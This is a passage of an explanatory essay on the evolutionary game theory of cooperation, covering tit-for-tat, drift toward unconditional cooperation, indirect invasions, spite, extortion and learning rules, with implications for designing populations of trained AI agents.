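Experiments with people give the network rule little support. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed 400 players, some on a fixed square lattice and others in a structure that changed after each interaction, and observed that such experiments show much less cooperation than spatial models predict. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) put groups of 24 people on five different networks and found that the choice of network had no significant effect on average contributions. Another human study had a similar outcome, and *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reuses its networks for language models.

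One reply is that the benefits in many experiments were too small. In the simulations of *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017), learners with two neighbours cooperated more on a fixed network than on a shuffled one when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 6, but not when it was 2, and the paper reports the same pattern in human experiments. This fits the rule that b/c must exceed the number of neighbours. But people also decide for themselves when to change their behaviour, whereas the rule assumes that strategies spread because more successful ones are copied more often. In AI training, the designer controls copying and can make that assumption true.

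### The dispute over Hamilton's rule

Biologists have argued for decades about how general Hamilton's rule is. Van Veelen cites one published claim that it "almost never holds" and another that inclusive fitness, the theory behind it, is as general as natural selection. Much of the disagreement arises because biologists define b and c in two different ways.

In the donation game, b and c are fixed and the effects of two agents' actions add up. Suppose instead that two cooperators each earn an extra d when they meet, with b = 3, c = 1, d = 1 and r = 0.2. Since rb = 0.6 is less than c, the rule rb > c predicts that cooperation will decline. But if x is the cooperators' share of the population, a cooperator meets another with probability 0.2 + 0.8x and earns 4(0.2 + 0.8x) − 1 on average, while a defector earns 2.4x. The difference is 0.8x − 0.2, so cooperators decline when their share is below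 one quarter and increase when it is above. With fixed r, b and c, the rule misses this threshold because its prediction is the same for every x.

Defenders of full generality define b and c differently. They fit a linear regression that predicts each agent's number of offspring in a generation from its own type and its partners' types, and use the two slopes as −c and b. The rule then always gives the correct direction of change, for any game, but b and c shift as the population changes. Allen (2025) also remarks in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that anyone who can fit the regression already knows whether the trait increased, so the rule predicts nothing new. Birch compares the rule in this form to the observation that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if the candidate wins more than 269 electoral votes.

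Birch accepts this criticism but still defends the rule as a way of sorting explanations. If a trait lowers its bearer's own lifetime reproduction and still spreads, then either its benefits go to relatives in the statistical sense or something other than selection, such as drift or mutation, is spreading it. This also holds for AI populations and is a useful check on any claim that selection made agents altruistic. Wild and West go further and argue that inclusive fitness can handle joint benefits such as d, either by adding a term for them or by assuming weak selection.

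Van Veelen's solution is a family of rules, each with as many terms as the game requires. For the example above, the condition is rb + r′d > c, where r′ = r + (1 − r)x. This gives the same threshold of one quarter. A reviewer doubted that biologists could estimate so many quantities in the field. Van Veelen replied that they should find out which version of the rule fits which behaviour, instead of testing whether Hamilton's rule holds.

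Unlike a field biologist, a designer who writes the payoff table can calculate each type's earnings for every mix of types. But in a rich simulated world, where an act of help has many delayed effects, nobody knows b and c in advance, so the inequality can help the designer choose what to vary but can't predict the outcome.

### What it means for selection to favour cooperation

Even where the inequalities are exact, selection can "favour" cooperation without making it likely to take over. For networks, Nowak compares a single cooperator's chance of taking over a population of N defectors with 1/N, the chance it would have if its type made no difference. In a population of 100, selection favours cooperation if that chance exceeds 1 per cent. Under weak selection the chance is only slightly higher than that, so the cooperator's line still dies out nearly 99 times out of 100. In the repeated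 game, "favour" means instead that an established population of tit-for-tat players can repel a few defectors.

Nowak's conditions do not guarantee lasting stability, because his calculations compare cooperators only with defectors and mostly leave out errors and a steady supply of new variants. When w > c/b, a population of tit-for-tat players is safe from unconditional defectors (ALLD). But tit-for-tat players have no advantage over unconditional cooperators, who earn exactly as much when no defectors are present.

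## Why can selection for cooperation produce agents that are easy to exploit?

Once every agent in a population cooperates, a tit-for-tat player and an unconditional cooperator (ALLC) behave identically, because they differ only in how they respond to defection. The readiness to retaliate is all that keeps defectors out, but selection acts on what agents earn, so it cannot preserve a trait that has no effect on earnings while everyone cooperates.

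### A tie that selection does not break

In this example, agents play a repeated donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. After each round, the chance of another is 0.9, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. The table shows what the agent on the left earns in a whole game.

| | Against ALLC | Against tit-for-tat | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | −1 |
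| ALLD | 30 | 3 | 0 |

An unconditional defector (ALLD) gains 3 in every round from ALLC, but only in the first round from tit-for-tat.

The payoffs to ALLC and tit-for-tat differ only in the last column, so if defectors make up a share d of the population, tit-for-tat earns 9d more than ALLC on average. With 10 per cent defectors, the advantage is 0.9 per game. With no defectors, the advantage is zero, so only neutral drift changes the shares of the two strategies.

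Suppose a copying error turns one of N tit-for-tat players into ALLC. The mutant scores the same as everyone else, so its chance of taking over is 1/N. That chance is smaller in a larger population, but a larger population also produces more mutants. If a share u of all copies turn into ALLC, each generation of N copies contains Nu mutants, and on average one in N of them will take over. Takeovers therefore begin at an average rate of u per generation whatever the population's size, though they take longer to complete in a large population. In AI training, u may be large. In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, for example, a language model rewrote every prompt it copied.

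Drift need not go all the way to ALLC before defectors can profit. If tit-for-tat players make up a share t of the population and ALLC the rest, a rare defector earns

3t + 30(1 − t) = 30 − 27t

while the residents earn 20. The defector does better when t is below 10/27, about 37 per cent.

The agents' behaviour gives no warning of this, since everyone cooperates in every round whatever the value of t.

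### Outbreaks of defection

The outcome after defectors enter depends on what share of the population still plays tit-for-tat. The replicator equation has an exact solution for these payoffs if the population is very large, there is no mutation and the first defectors are few.

| Tit-for-tat's share when defectors appear | Defectors' highest share | Tit-for-tat's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | They do not spread | 40% |
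| 30% | 4% | 46% |
| 20% | 30% | 69% |
| 10% | 79% | 99% |
| 5% | They take over | 0% |

In the middle rows, defectors multiply by exploiting ALLC, and ALLC dwindles. The defectors then mostly meet tit-for-tat players, from whom they earn 3, and other defectors, from whom they earn nothing. Tit-for-tat players earn 20 from each other, so the outbreak ends with more tit-for-tat than before. But if tit-for-tat starts below 1/18 of the population (5.6 per cent), too few of its players remain to support one another, and defection becomes permanent.

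Cooperation is therefore in more danger when defectors are rare than when they appear often. If they appear often, one will arrive soon after tit-for-tat slips below 37 per cent, and the spread of defection will remove many of the unconditional cooperators. If they are rare, drift may have carried tit-for-tat below 5.6 per cent before the next one appears.

*A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* compares the process to forest fires. In its simulation, agents live on a lattice, and unconditional cooperators (ALLC) accumulate like trees until a defecting mutant appears and defection spreads through them like fire. Gaps between colonies of cooperators keep defection from reaching all of them at once.

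### Mistakes and the cost of memory

So far ALLC has spread only by luck, but selection favours it if agents make mistakes. Suppose each agent does the opposite of what it intends in 1 per cent of rounds. When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they keep taking turns defecting until the game ends or another mistake intervenes. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) shows that in an endless game two tit-for-tat players spend equal time in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare mistakes are. With b = 3 and c = 1, they average 1 per round instead of 2.

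The damage is smaller in a ten-round game, but it is still enough for selection to favour ALLC over tit-for-tat. At a 1 per cent error rate, two tit-for-tat players score 18.3 each. An ALLC mutant among them scores 19.5, because it does not retaliate after a mistake. ALLC spreads until it makes up about 93 per cent of the population, where the small amount tit-for-tat gains by retaliating against ALLC's mistakes equals what it loses in cycles of retaliation with its own kind. Selection alone therefore carries ALLC well past about 62 per cent, the share above which defectors can invade.

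Generous tit-for-tat is an intermediate strategy that answers cooperation with cooperation but forgives a defection with some probability q. Moderate generosity is a good way to handle mistakes because it repairs them without leaving the strategy defenceless. In the ten-round game without errors, a defector earns 3 + 27q from it, which is less than 20 as long as q is below 17/27, about 63 per cent.

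Nothing holds generosity at a moderate level. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, describes two simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. The first began with 99 random strategies and one close to tit-for-tat. Near-defectors did best while there were plenty of agents to exploit. When those agents ran out, the strategies close to tit-for-tat grew, but generous tit-for-tat then replaced them. In the second simulation, which added new mutants over a much longer run, generous tit-for-tat also became dominant. More forgiving strategies then drifted in, and defecting ones invaded. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* finds the same sequence by calculating each mutant's chance of taking over. In a population of 100 defectors, a tit-for-tat mutant succeeds with probability 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 for a neutral mutant. Unconditional cooperators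 (ALLC) then easily invade tit-for-tat, and defectors undermine ALLC.

Using memory may also reduce a player's payoff. A tit-for-tat player must remember its partner's last move, whereas ALLC needs no memory. If this lowers tit-for-tat's payoff by 0.1 per game, ALLC does better whenever 9d is less than 0.1, or when defectors are below about 1.1 per cent. Language-model agents charged for the length of their prompts or outputs would face such a penalty. *In and out of equilibrium II* studies small penalties of this kind and finds that any invader of ALLD must then exceed a fixed minimum share of the population, an advantage no cooperative strategy has. Average cooperation can then lie anywhere between zero and the level reached without such penalties, depending on how small the penalties are and how large the population is.

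### Why a cleverer strategy does not solve the problem

One might hope to replace tit-for-tat with a strategy that has no such weakness. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that there is none. (A pure strategy is one that leaves nothing to chance: it prescribes a definite move after every possible history of play.) Their argument, which Brembs sets out, uses two relatives of tit-for-tat:

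- Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row.
- Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and copies its partner's last move from then on.

Tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats always cooperate with each other, so they tie. But copying errors can introduce a few suspicious players, which defect in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat answers the first defection, so the two players take turns defecting for the rest of the game, and tit-for-tat scores 8.9 over ten rounds. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the first defection, so both players cooperate from the second round on, and tit-for-two-tats scores 17. It therefore displaces tit-for-tat by selection, without drift.

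The same construction works against every pure strategy. When copies of a strategy play each other, most possible histories never occur. A second strategy that differs from the first only in those histories will tie with it. A third can then bring about one of those histories in a way that rewards the second. In the donation game, the condition Brembs gives for the proof becomes w > c/b, which is the same condition under which tit-for-tat withstands unconditional defectors. So no pure reciprocal strategy is safe against every combination of newcomers, even where reciprocity can work.

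*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) calls this kind of attack an indirect invasion. A mutant that earns the same payoff as the residents spreads by drift, which allows another strategy to invade that could not have done so by itself. For example, unconditional cooperators (ALLC) can spread this way and allow unconditional defectors (ALLD) to invade. The paper states that no strategy in the repeated game resists every indirect invasion, whatever its level of cooperation.

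Defection is also open to invasion, even though ALLD can resist a rare tit-for-tat player. Suspicious tit-for-tat ties with ALLD because neither ever cooperates first, so its share of the population can drift upward. If that share reaches a little over 10 per cent in the ten-round game, a strategy that cooperates twice before it starts copying can invade. It loses 1.9 to each defector and earns 17 from each suspicious player. In principle, then, populations should move back and forth between cooperation and defection.

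García and van Veelen tested whether this happens by running simulations in which each strategy was a finite automaton, a machine whose state determines its move and changes in response to the partner's move. Mutation could add or delete states, so strategies could become arbitrarily complicated. The payoffs were those of the donation game used here, with 1 added in every round, and games lasted four rounds on average. Cooperation rose and collapsed repeatedly. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the transitions out of an equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to all of them in populations of 1,000. Large populations were nearly always in a Nash equilibrium, in which no single agent can gain by switching strategy. Finding a population in equilibrium is therefore poor evidence that it will stay there.

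García and van Veelen conclude that greater intelligence will not end the cycles, since their theorem covers every deterministic strategy, including those that no computer could carry out. They think the way new strategies arise matters more. Their conclusion holds for the game they analyse, in which players never make mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if every move has some chance of going wrong. To be stable, the strategy must be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes make every sequence occur occasionally, so two strategies that differ anywhere will eventually earn different amounts. Unconditional defection meets this condition, and so does a modified tit-for-tat. Ordinary tit-for-tat does not, as the feuds that follow its mistakes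 show.

### How much of the time is a population cooperative?

If cooperation comes and goes, the practical question is how long each phase lasts. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) analysed three strategies, always cooperate (ALLC), always defect (ALLD) and tit-for-tat, in finite populations with mutation. The population moved from ALLD to tit-for-tat, then to ALLC and back to ALLD. Surprisingly, it can spend almost all of its time at tit-for-tat, even though ALLD is the only strategy against which every alternative does strictly worse. A population can therefore be vulnerable at every stage of the cycle and still cooperate most of the time.

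This result may depend partly on how the model was set up. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, point out that two of the three strategies in such a model are cooperative, so when selection is weak, mutation alone produces more cooperators than defectors. The 2005 model also reduced tit-for-tat's payoff because of its complexity, so ALLC displaced it by selection rather than drift. García and Traulsen simulated 20 agents playing ten-round games without that reduction. The population spent much of its time cooperating, somewhere between all tit-for-tat and all ALLC. Cooperation fell modestly when they added the remaining strategies that respond to a partner's last move.

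The result can reverse when players make mistakes. In their 2007 paper, Imhof and colleagues put the same three strategies into an endlessly repeated game with occasional errors, and assumed a large population in which mutation is very rare. The population then spends virtually all its time in a state where everyone plays ALLD. This happens because the chance that a single tit-for-tat mutant takes over from ALLD shrinks exponentially as the population grows, while the chances that ALLC takes over from tit-for-tat and ALLD from ALLC do not approach zero.

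In other models, cooperation swings up and down with no apparent pattern instead of settling into a regular cycle. *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) found that such chaotic swings can occur even with strategies that remember only the previous round.

Cooperation did arise and last in one experiment, however. In *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines*, Kuan and Salecha (2020) evolved populations of 20 automata, whose state changes could be random, for 1,000 iterations. When the lowest scorers died in every iteration, cooperation emerged consistently. Grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its partner defects and then never cooperates again, sustained it. More forgiving mutants appeared but did not spread. This is a counterexample to drift, but a limited one. The runs were short, and García and van Veelen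 note that an earlier study needed up to 90,000 generations for cycles to become prevalent. Kuan and Salecha also could not establish that grim trigger is evolutionarily stable. In addition, their mutation step kept producing slightly exploitative machines, which may have put forgiving ones at a disadvantage.

### Making naivety costly

Drift towards ALLC stops when unconditional cooperators regularly earn less than agents that can retaliate. This can happen when the residents themselves exploit unconditional cooperators. A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning one of the two higher payoffs (3 or 2 in this game) and changes it after earning one of the two lower ones (0 or −1). If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. But if the partner is an unconditional cooperator, the mistake earns the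 player 3, so it keeps defecting until another mistake interrupts it. ALLC averages about 0.5 per round against win-stay, lose-shift players, who earn about 2 from each other, so ALLC cannot drift into a population of them.

An unconditional defector also does worse than the win-stay, lose-shift residents. It exploits them every second round, for an average payoff of 1.5. Imhof and colleagues find that when ALLC, ALLD, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift compete and players sometimes make mistakes, the outcome depends on whether b/c exceeds 2. In their calculations for c = 1, a population of 10,000 spends 92 per cent of its time at ALLD when b = 2, 96.5 per cent at win-stay, lose-shift when b = 2.5, and practically all of it at win-stay, lose-shift when b = 3. Tit-for-tat is never the final winner, but without it b/c would have to exceed 3 for win-stay, lose-shift to win.

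A designer may not want this solution, because win-stay, lose-shift resists exploitation partly by exploiting anyone who is trusting. An AI agent that followed it would cheat a kind partner for as long as it benefited from doing so.

Developers can also keep some defectors in the population. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, simulated populations in which agents usually imitate better scorers but sometimes adopt a strategy at random. In populations of 100 agents that respond to a partner's last move, cooperation was highest when between 1 and 3 per cent of updates were random. When 0.01 per cent were random, defecting strategies were the most common.

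A smaller model shows how the effect arises. It has three strategies: always defect (ALLD), always cooperate (ALLC) and a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten. Cooperation is hard to sustain because helping takes 0.7 from the helper's payoff and adds only 1 to the recipient's. When mutation was very rare, the population drifted from generous tit-for-tat to ALLC, and then ALLD took over and dominated almost all the time. At mutation rates between about 2.5 and 6 per cent, most players used generous tit-for-tat, and about 90 per cent of moves were cooperative. Mutation kept a few defectors in the population, so generous tit-for-tat earned more than ALLC. It also kept adding reciprocators to populations of defectors until there were enough of them to benefit from one another. Even higher rates reduced cooperation, because defection does well when most strategies in the population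 are random.

Mutation is an imprecise way to keep defectors in the population, since it also produces ALLC mutants. Lotem, Fishman and Stone argued in 1999 for permanent defectors, individuals that never cooperate and that selection does not remove. In the ten-round game without errors, if 5 of 100 places are reserved for ALLD and the other 95 agents evolve, tit-for-tat averages 18.95 and ALLC 18.5. If agents reproduce one at a time, with probability proportional to their earnings, the chance that an ALLC mutant takes over the 95 places falls from 1 in 95 to about 1 in 360. With ten permanent defectors, it is about 1 in 1,900. The drawback is that tit-for-tat players earn less than the 20 they would earn without permanent defectors, averaging 18.95 with five and 17.9 with ten.

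But permanent unconditional defectors test only whether an agent can resist a partner that defects from the start, so agents may still be exploitable in later rounds. Suppose an agent cooperates for the rest of the game if its partner cooperates in round one, and otherwise defects. Against ALLD it loses 1, just as tit-for-tat does. It also earns 20 from every cooperator, so it ties with tit-for-tat and its share can drift upwards even with permanent defectors in the population. An exploiter that cooperated once and then always defected would earn 29 from this agent but only 4.7 from tit-for-tat. Ignoring the permanent defectors, the exploiter would do better than the residents in a mixture of these two agents once tit-for-tat's share fell below 37 per cent.

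Training therefore has to include exploiters that differ in when and how they defect, and it has to keep reintroducing them. García and Traulsen reach a similar requirement by considering AI design. They distinguish between how cooperation emerges among agents that all learn in the same way and how to build one agent that can cope with others. The second problem is harder in one respect, because the designer cannot assume that the others share the agent's goals or its learning algorithm. Such an agent should cooperate where it can and avoid being exploited by selfish partners. Most evolutionary models test a strategy against only a handful of types, and García and Traulsen think companies are unlikely to fully disclose how their commercial agents work, so the designer has to guess which exploiters to include.

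No list of training partners can be complete. Each round has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds can unfold in more than a million ways. If the training partners never produce a particular history, an agent's response to it doesn't affect its score, and drift can change that response freely. Deliberate mistakes during training would help by producing some of the missing histories. But they would also reward forgiveness, so exploiters would have to be common enough among the training partners to outweigh that reward.

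## How do scoring, population size and learning change what is selected?

A designer who cannot list every exploiter still decides how many agents compete for each place, how an agent's score affects how often it is copied, and how agents learn. Each of these choices can change which strategy wins, even if the game's payoffs stay the same.

### Gaining by harming others

In a population of fixed size, an agent spreads by outscoring the others, and it can do that by lowering their scores as well as by raising its own. Suppose an agent pays c to take h from one of the other N − 1 agents, chosen at random. Its own score falls by c, and the average score of the others falls by h/(N − 1). It therefore gains on them only if

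h > c(N − 1)

In a population of two, the harm only has to exceed the loss to whoever inflicts it. It must exceed eleven times that loss in a population of twelve, and 999 times in a population of 1,000.

W. D. Hamilton called such behaviour spite in 1970 and explained it by negative relatedness. No agent can meet itself, so even under random matching a cooperator is slightly less likely than a defector to meet a cooperator. This difference in probability is the relatedness, r = −1/(N − 1). Harm h is a negative benefit, so substituting b = −h into Hamilton's rule, rb > c, gives the condition above.

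Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that harming a rival is selfish when it frees places in the next generation for the harmer's own offspring. They call an act spiteful only if it leaves the actor with fewer surviving offspring, and they argue that selection can favour such an act only when the actor singles out less related victims. Whether the harm is called selfish or spiteful, the population size N includes only the agents that compete for the same places. If a designer splits 10,000 agents into groups of four and refills each group from its own members, N is 4.

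A small population size N also puts helpers at a greater disadvantage, because their help strengthens a competitor. In the one-shot donation game, a defector's payoff exceeds a cooperator's by c + b/(N − 1). With b = 3 and c = 1, the difference is close to 1 in a large population, 1.27 in a population of twelve and 4 in a population of two.

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, adapted the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy to this setting. The basic requirement is that a single mutant must not outscore the average resident. If everyone plays everyone, a strategy S meets it against a mutant M when

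E(M, S) ≤ [E(S, M) + (N − 2) E(S, S)] / (N − 1)

When N is very large, the resident's score against the mutant hardly counts, and the requirement becomes the usual E(M, S) ≤ E(S, S). When N is 2, it becomes E(M, S) ≤ E(S, M), so S must never lose a match. In the ten-round donation game, an unconditional defector (ALLD) in a population of two scores 3 and its tit-for-tat partner scores −1. In a population of three, the defector still averages 3 per match, but the two tit-for-tat players average 9.5 because they also play each other.

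Economists have used Schaffer's concept to model conflict. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) finds that small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries, evolve to reject peaceful divisions that they would accept in a Nash equilibrium. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* similarly finds that players enter contests more often and put more effort into them. A large population does not always prevent harmful behaviour. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) shows that agents can also come to harm others while lowering their own payoffs when their networks change along with their behaviour.

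### How scores become copies

Many evolutionary algorithms use tournaments, in which the higher scorer of a small sample replaces the lower. If the two contestants have just played each other, any harm falls on the very rival that an agent must beat, so harm pays whenever h exceeds c, however large the population. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a version of the replicator equation that Morgan and Steiglitz proposed for selection on such local outcomes:

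dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ (gᵢⱼ − gⱼᵢ) xⱼ

Here gᵢⱼ is what strategy i earns against strategy j, so only the difference between the two players' payoffs matters. Tit-for-tat earns 4 less than ALLD when they play the ten-round game, and the 20 it earns against another tit-for-tat player cancels out. Its share therefore shrinks whenever defectors are present.

Morgan and Steiglitz also allowed intermediate cases, in which an agent's fitness is its own payoff minus a fraction β of its partner's. In the ten-round game, tit-for-tat has fitness 20(1 − β) when paired with its own kind and a rare defector has fitness 3 + β, so tit-for-tat resists invasion as long as β is below 17/21, about 0.81. A designer can keep β at zero by drawing tournament contestants without regard to who played whom.

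Keeping only the top-scoring half of the agents raises a different problem, because a tiny lead then counts as much as a huge one. With no defectors present and the memory cost of 0.1 per game from the earlier example, tit-for-tat scores 19.9 and ALLC scores 20. If agents leave copies in proportion to their scores, ALLC takes about 1,800 generations to grow from 1 to 99 per cent of the population. If instead the top half survive and each leaves two copies, ALLC's share doubles every generation and reaches 100 per cent in seven, assuming scores contain no noise. The same rule would favour tit-for-tat just as strongly if enough defectors were present to put it ahead.

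A cutoff also makes targeted harm worthwhile. If six of twelve agents survive, the agent in seventh place needs only to overtake the one in sixth. If it can see the ranking, it gains by harming that rival whenever the harm h minus its own loss c exceeds the gap between their scores, provided the loss does not drop it behind the agent in eighth. Hiding the ranking from the agents removes that opportunity.

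Softer rules let lower scorers reproduce too. In Nowak (2026), *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, an agent compares itself with a random other and copies it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is roughly the other's lead in payoff per game and β now stands for the strength of selection. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of copying is 52 per cent at β = 1, 73 per cent at β = 10 and almost 100 per cent at β = 100.

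The preprint extends the work of Tkadlec and colleagues on mutation to much larger populations. In one test, helping reduced the helper's payoff by 0.95 and raised the partner's by 1, so cooperation was barely worthwhile. With 1,000 agents, β = 100 and mutation rates between 0.5 and 5 per cent, the population cooperated nearly all the time. At rates below 0.01 per cent, it spent more time defecting than cooperating. Populations of 100 did much worse. Nowak suggests that mutation keeps a large population diverse, which slows the drift towards ALLC, but shortens the cooperative periods in a small population. Extremely strong selection narrowed the useful range of mutation rates, because a population needs some chance events to escape from defection.

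These results depend on how the simulation generates new strategies. Each strategy lists the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome, and mutation often set these probabilities close to 0 or 1. When mutation drew them evenly from the whole range, the process became far less efficient. A language model that rewrites prompts may not produce strategies with such extreme probabilities, so a designer cannot simply reuse the mutation rates that worked here.

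### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant, after a matrix in their proof. An extortionate one enforces

P₁ − P = χ(P₂ − P), with χ > 1

where P₁ is the extortioner's payoff per round, P₂ is the partner's and P is the payoff when both defect. In the donation game P is zero, so with χ = 2 the extortioner earns exactly twice what its partner earns.

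*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives formulas for such strategies. With b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2, one of them cooperates with probability 5/7 after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. The table shows the payoffs per round against partners that cooperate at random at a fixed rate.

| Partner cooperates in | Partner earns | Extortioner earns |
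|---|---|---|
| No rounds | 0 | 0 |
| Half of all rounds | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| All rounds | 1.14 | 2.29 |

The partner does best by always cooperating, although it earns less than the 2 it would get with a fair player. An agent that learns to raise its own reward will therefore learn to always cooperate, despite the unfair split.

Extortion does less well in a population because extortioners meet each other more often as they spread, and two extortioners earn nothing from each other. They can survive by exploiting unconditional cooperators. In this example, the two types balance when extortioners make up 20 per cent of the population and everyone earns about 1.83, but a defector entering that mixture would earn 2.4. In simulations with all strategies that remember one round, Hilbe and colleagues found that selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer.

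In larger populations, extortioners helped cooperation get started. They tie with ALLD, so they can spread through a population of defectors by neutral drift, and win-stay, lose-shift can then replace them. Tit-for-tat also made this transition possible.

Extortion can last when two separate populations play each other, since extortioners then never meet their own kind. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts living inside them. Neither extorted the other when both evolved at the same speed, but when the symbionts evolved faster, they adapted to their hosts, and the hosts came to extort them. In one case the hosts took more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average. A designer who trains, say, buyers against sellers should therefore watch how often each population updates, because the one that changes more slowly may come to extort the other.

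### Generosity, partners and rivals

A generous strategy does the opposite of an extortionate one by accepting the larger share of any loss. If R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, the strategy enforces P₁ − R = χ(P₂ − R), again with χ above 1. The partner still loses by defecting, but the generous player loses more. With R = 2 and χ = 1.5, if the partner's defections lower its own payoff to 1.6, the generous player's payoff falls to 1.4.

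Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated how generous such a strategy can afford to be. They call a strategy robust if no mutant has more than the neutral chance, 1/N, of replacing it. Under weak selection, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust if

χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1)

The limit is 1 in a population of two, which leaves no room for generosity. It rises to 1.25 with three agents and 1.73 with ten, and approaches 2 in very large populations. Above the limit, generosity starts to become naivety. For example, a generous tit-for-tat player that forgives two defections in three gives its partner exactly 2 per round whatever the partner does, so the partner loses nothing by defecting.

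Stewart and Plotkin also simulated 100 agents with b = 3 and c = 1. When only zero-determinant strategies could arise, populations moved from extortion to generosity. When any strategy that remembers one round could arise, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. But neutral drift can still replace a robust strategy. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games* (2021), large populations favour generosity, but generous strategies nearly disappear when agents play in groups of ten. A designer who wants generosity should therefore combine many competitors with few players per game.

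*Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) fits these findings into a broader classification of strategies. A partner aims for mutual cooperation and lowers the payoff of anyone who refuses it. A rival never earns less than its opponent. Tit-for-tat, its generous version and win-stay, lose-shift can all be partners, while ALLD and extortioners are rivals. ALLC is neither, since it never punishes and never comes out ahead. In a game that may end, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival, because a partner must never defect first and a rival must never cooperate first.

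Selection favours partners when cooperation brings a large benefit, populations are large, relationships last and errors are rare. It favours rivals when populations are small or games are short. If a game is too short, no partner strategies exist. They do exist in a small population, but rivalry succeeds there because an agent needs only to beat the few others.

Experiments with people also show that beating an opponent differs from earning a lot. In studies that Hilbe and colleagues review, an extortionate program outscored every human it played, but a generous program earned more on average. Many people gave up money rather than accept an unequal split, though they were less willing to do so when they knew they were playing a computer. Ranking the programs by matches won would pick the extortionate one, while ranking them by total payoff would pick the generous one.

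Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, compared 164 strategies, including some they had trained with evolutionary algorithms. The strategies trained to maximise total payoff were the best at invading other populations. The strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes, opening sequences of moves that let copies of a strategy recognise each other. Selecting for resistance to invasion can therefore produce agents that cooperate reliably with copies of themselves but treat other agents differently.

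### When the payoffs evolve too

All these models fix the payoffs in advance. In Stewart and Plotkin (2014), *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, mutations could change the payoffs as well as the strategies. A larger benefit (b) came with a larger cost (c), and one set of simulations used b = 1.25c + 1.75.

| Cost c | Benefit b | Mutual cooperation earns | b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
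| 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 1.43 |

Selection raised the stakes because cooperators gained more as b − c increased. But b/c fell at the same time, so fewer cooperative strategies could resist defectors. Defection eventually took over, and average payoffs often declined even though mutual cooperation would have yielded more than ever.

The collapse depends on this trade-off, since cooperation survived when mutations raised the benefit without raising the cost. Stewart and Plotkin also used populations of 100 with very rare mutation, conditions in which cooperation often failed in Nowak's 2026 simulations too. In their example b/c never falls below 1.25, and Nowak's larger populations cooperated at ratios much closer to 1. His results suggest that a larger population and more mutation might prevent the collapse, but they don't settle the question because he kept the payoffs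 fixed. A designer can also hold the payoffs constant in a simple game, but in an open-ended world, agents that invent new ways to trade may raise the stakes themselves.

### Agents that learn

Agents can also change without being copied. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) simulated 200,000 agents that met in random pairs, played a game once and then adjusted their probabilities of choosing each action. Some used policy gradient, which shifts these probabilities in the direction that would have raised the agent's reward against its current partner. Others used learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which also predicts and accounts for how the partner will adjust.

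In the Stag Hunt, two agents that both hunt a stag earn s each, an agent that hunts a hare earns 1, and an agent that hunts a stag alone earns nothing. Policy-gradient agents that started near fifty-fifty all ended up hunting hares, whereas LOLA agents all ended up hunting stags. When the two types were mixed at s = 1.8, everyone ended up hunting stags only if LOLA agents made up more than 86 per cent of the population. Hunting a stag has the higher expected reward only if the partner does so with probability above 1/s, which is 56 per cent here, so the policy-gradient agents started just below the threshold. At s = 2 the threshold falls to 50 per cent, and no LOLA agents were needed. A designer could get the better outcome by changing the learning rule, the reward or the starting point.

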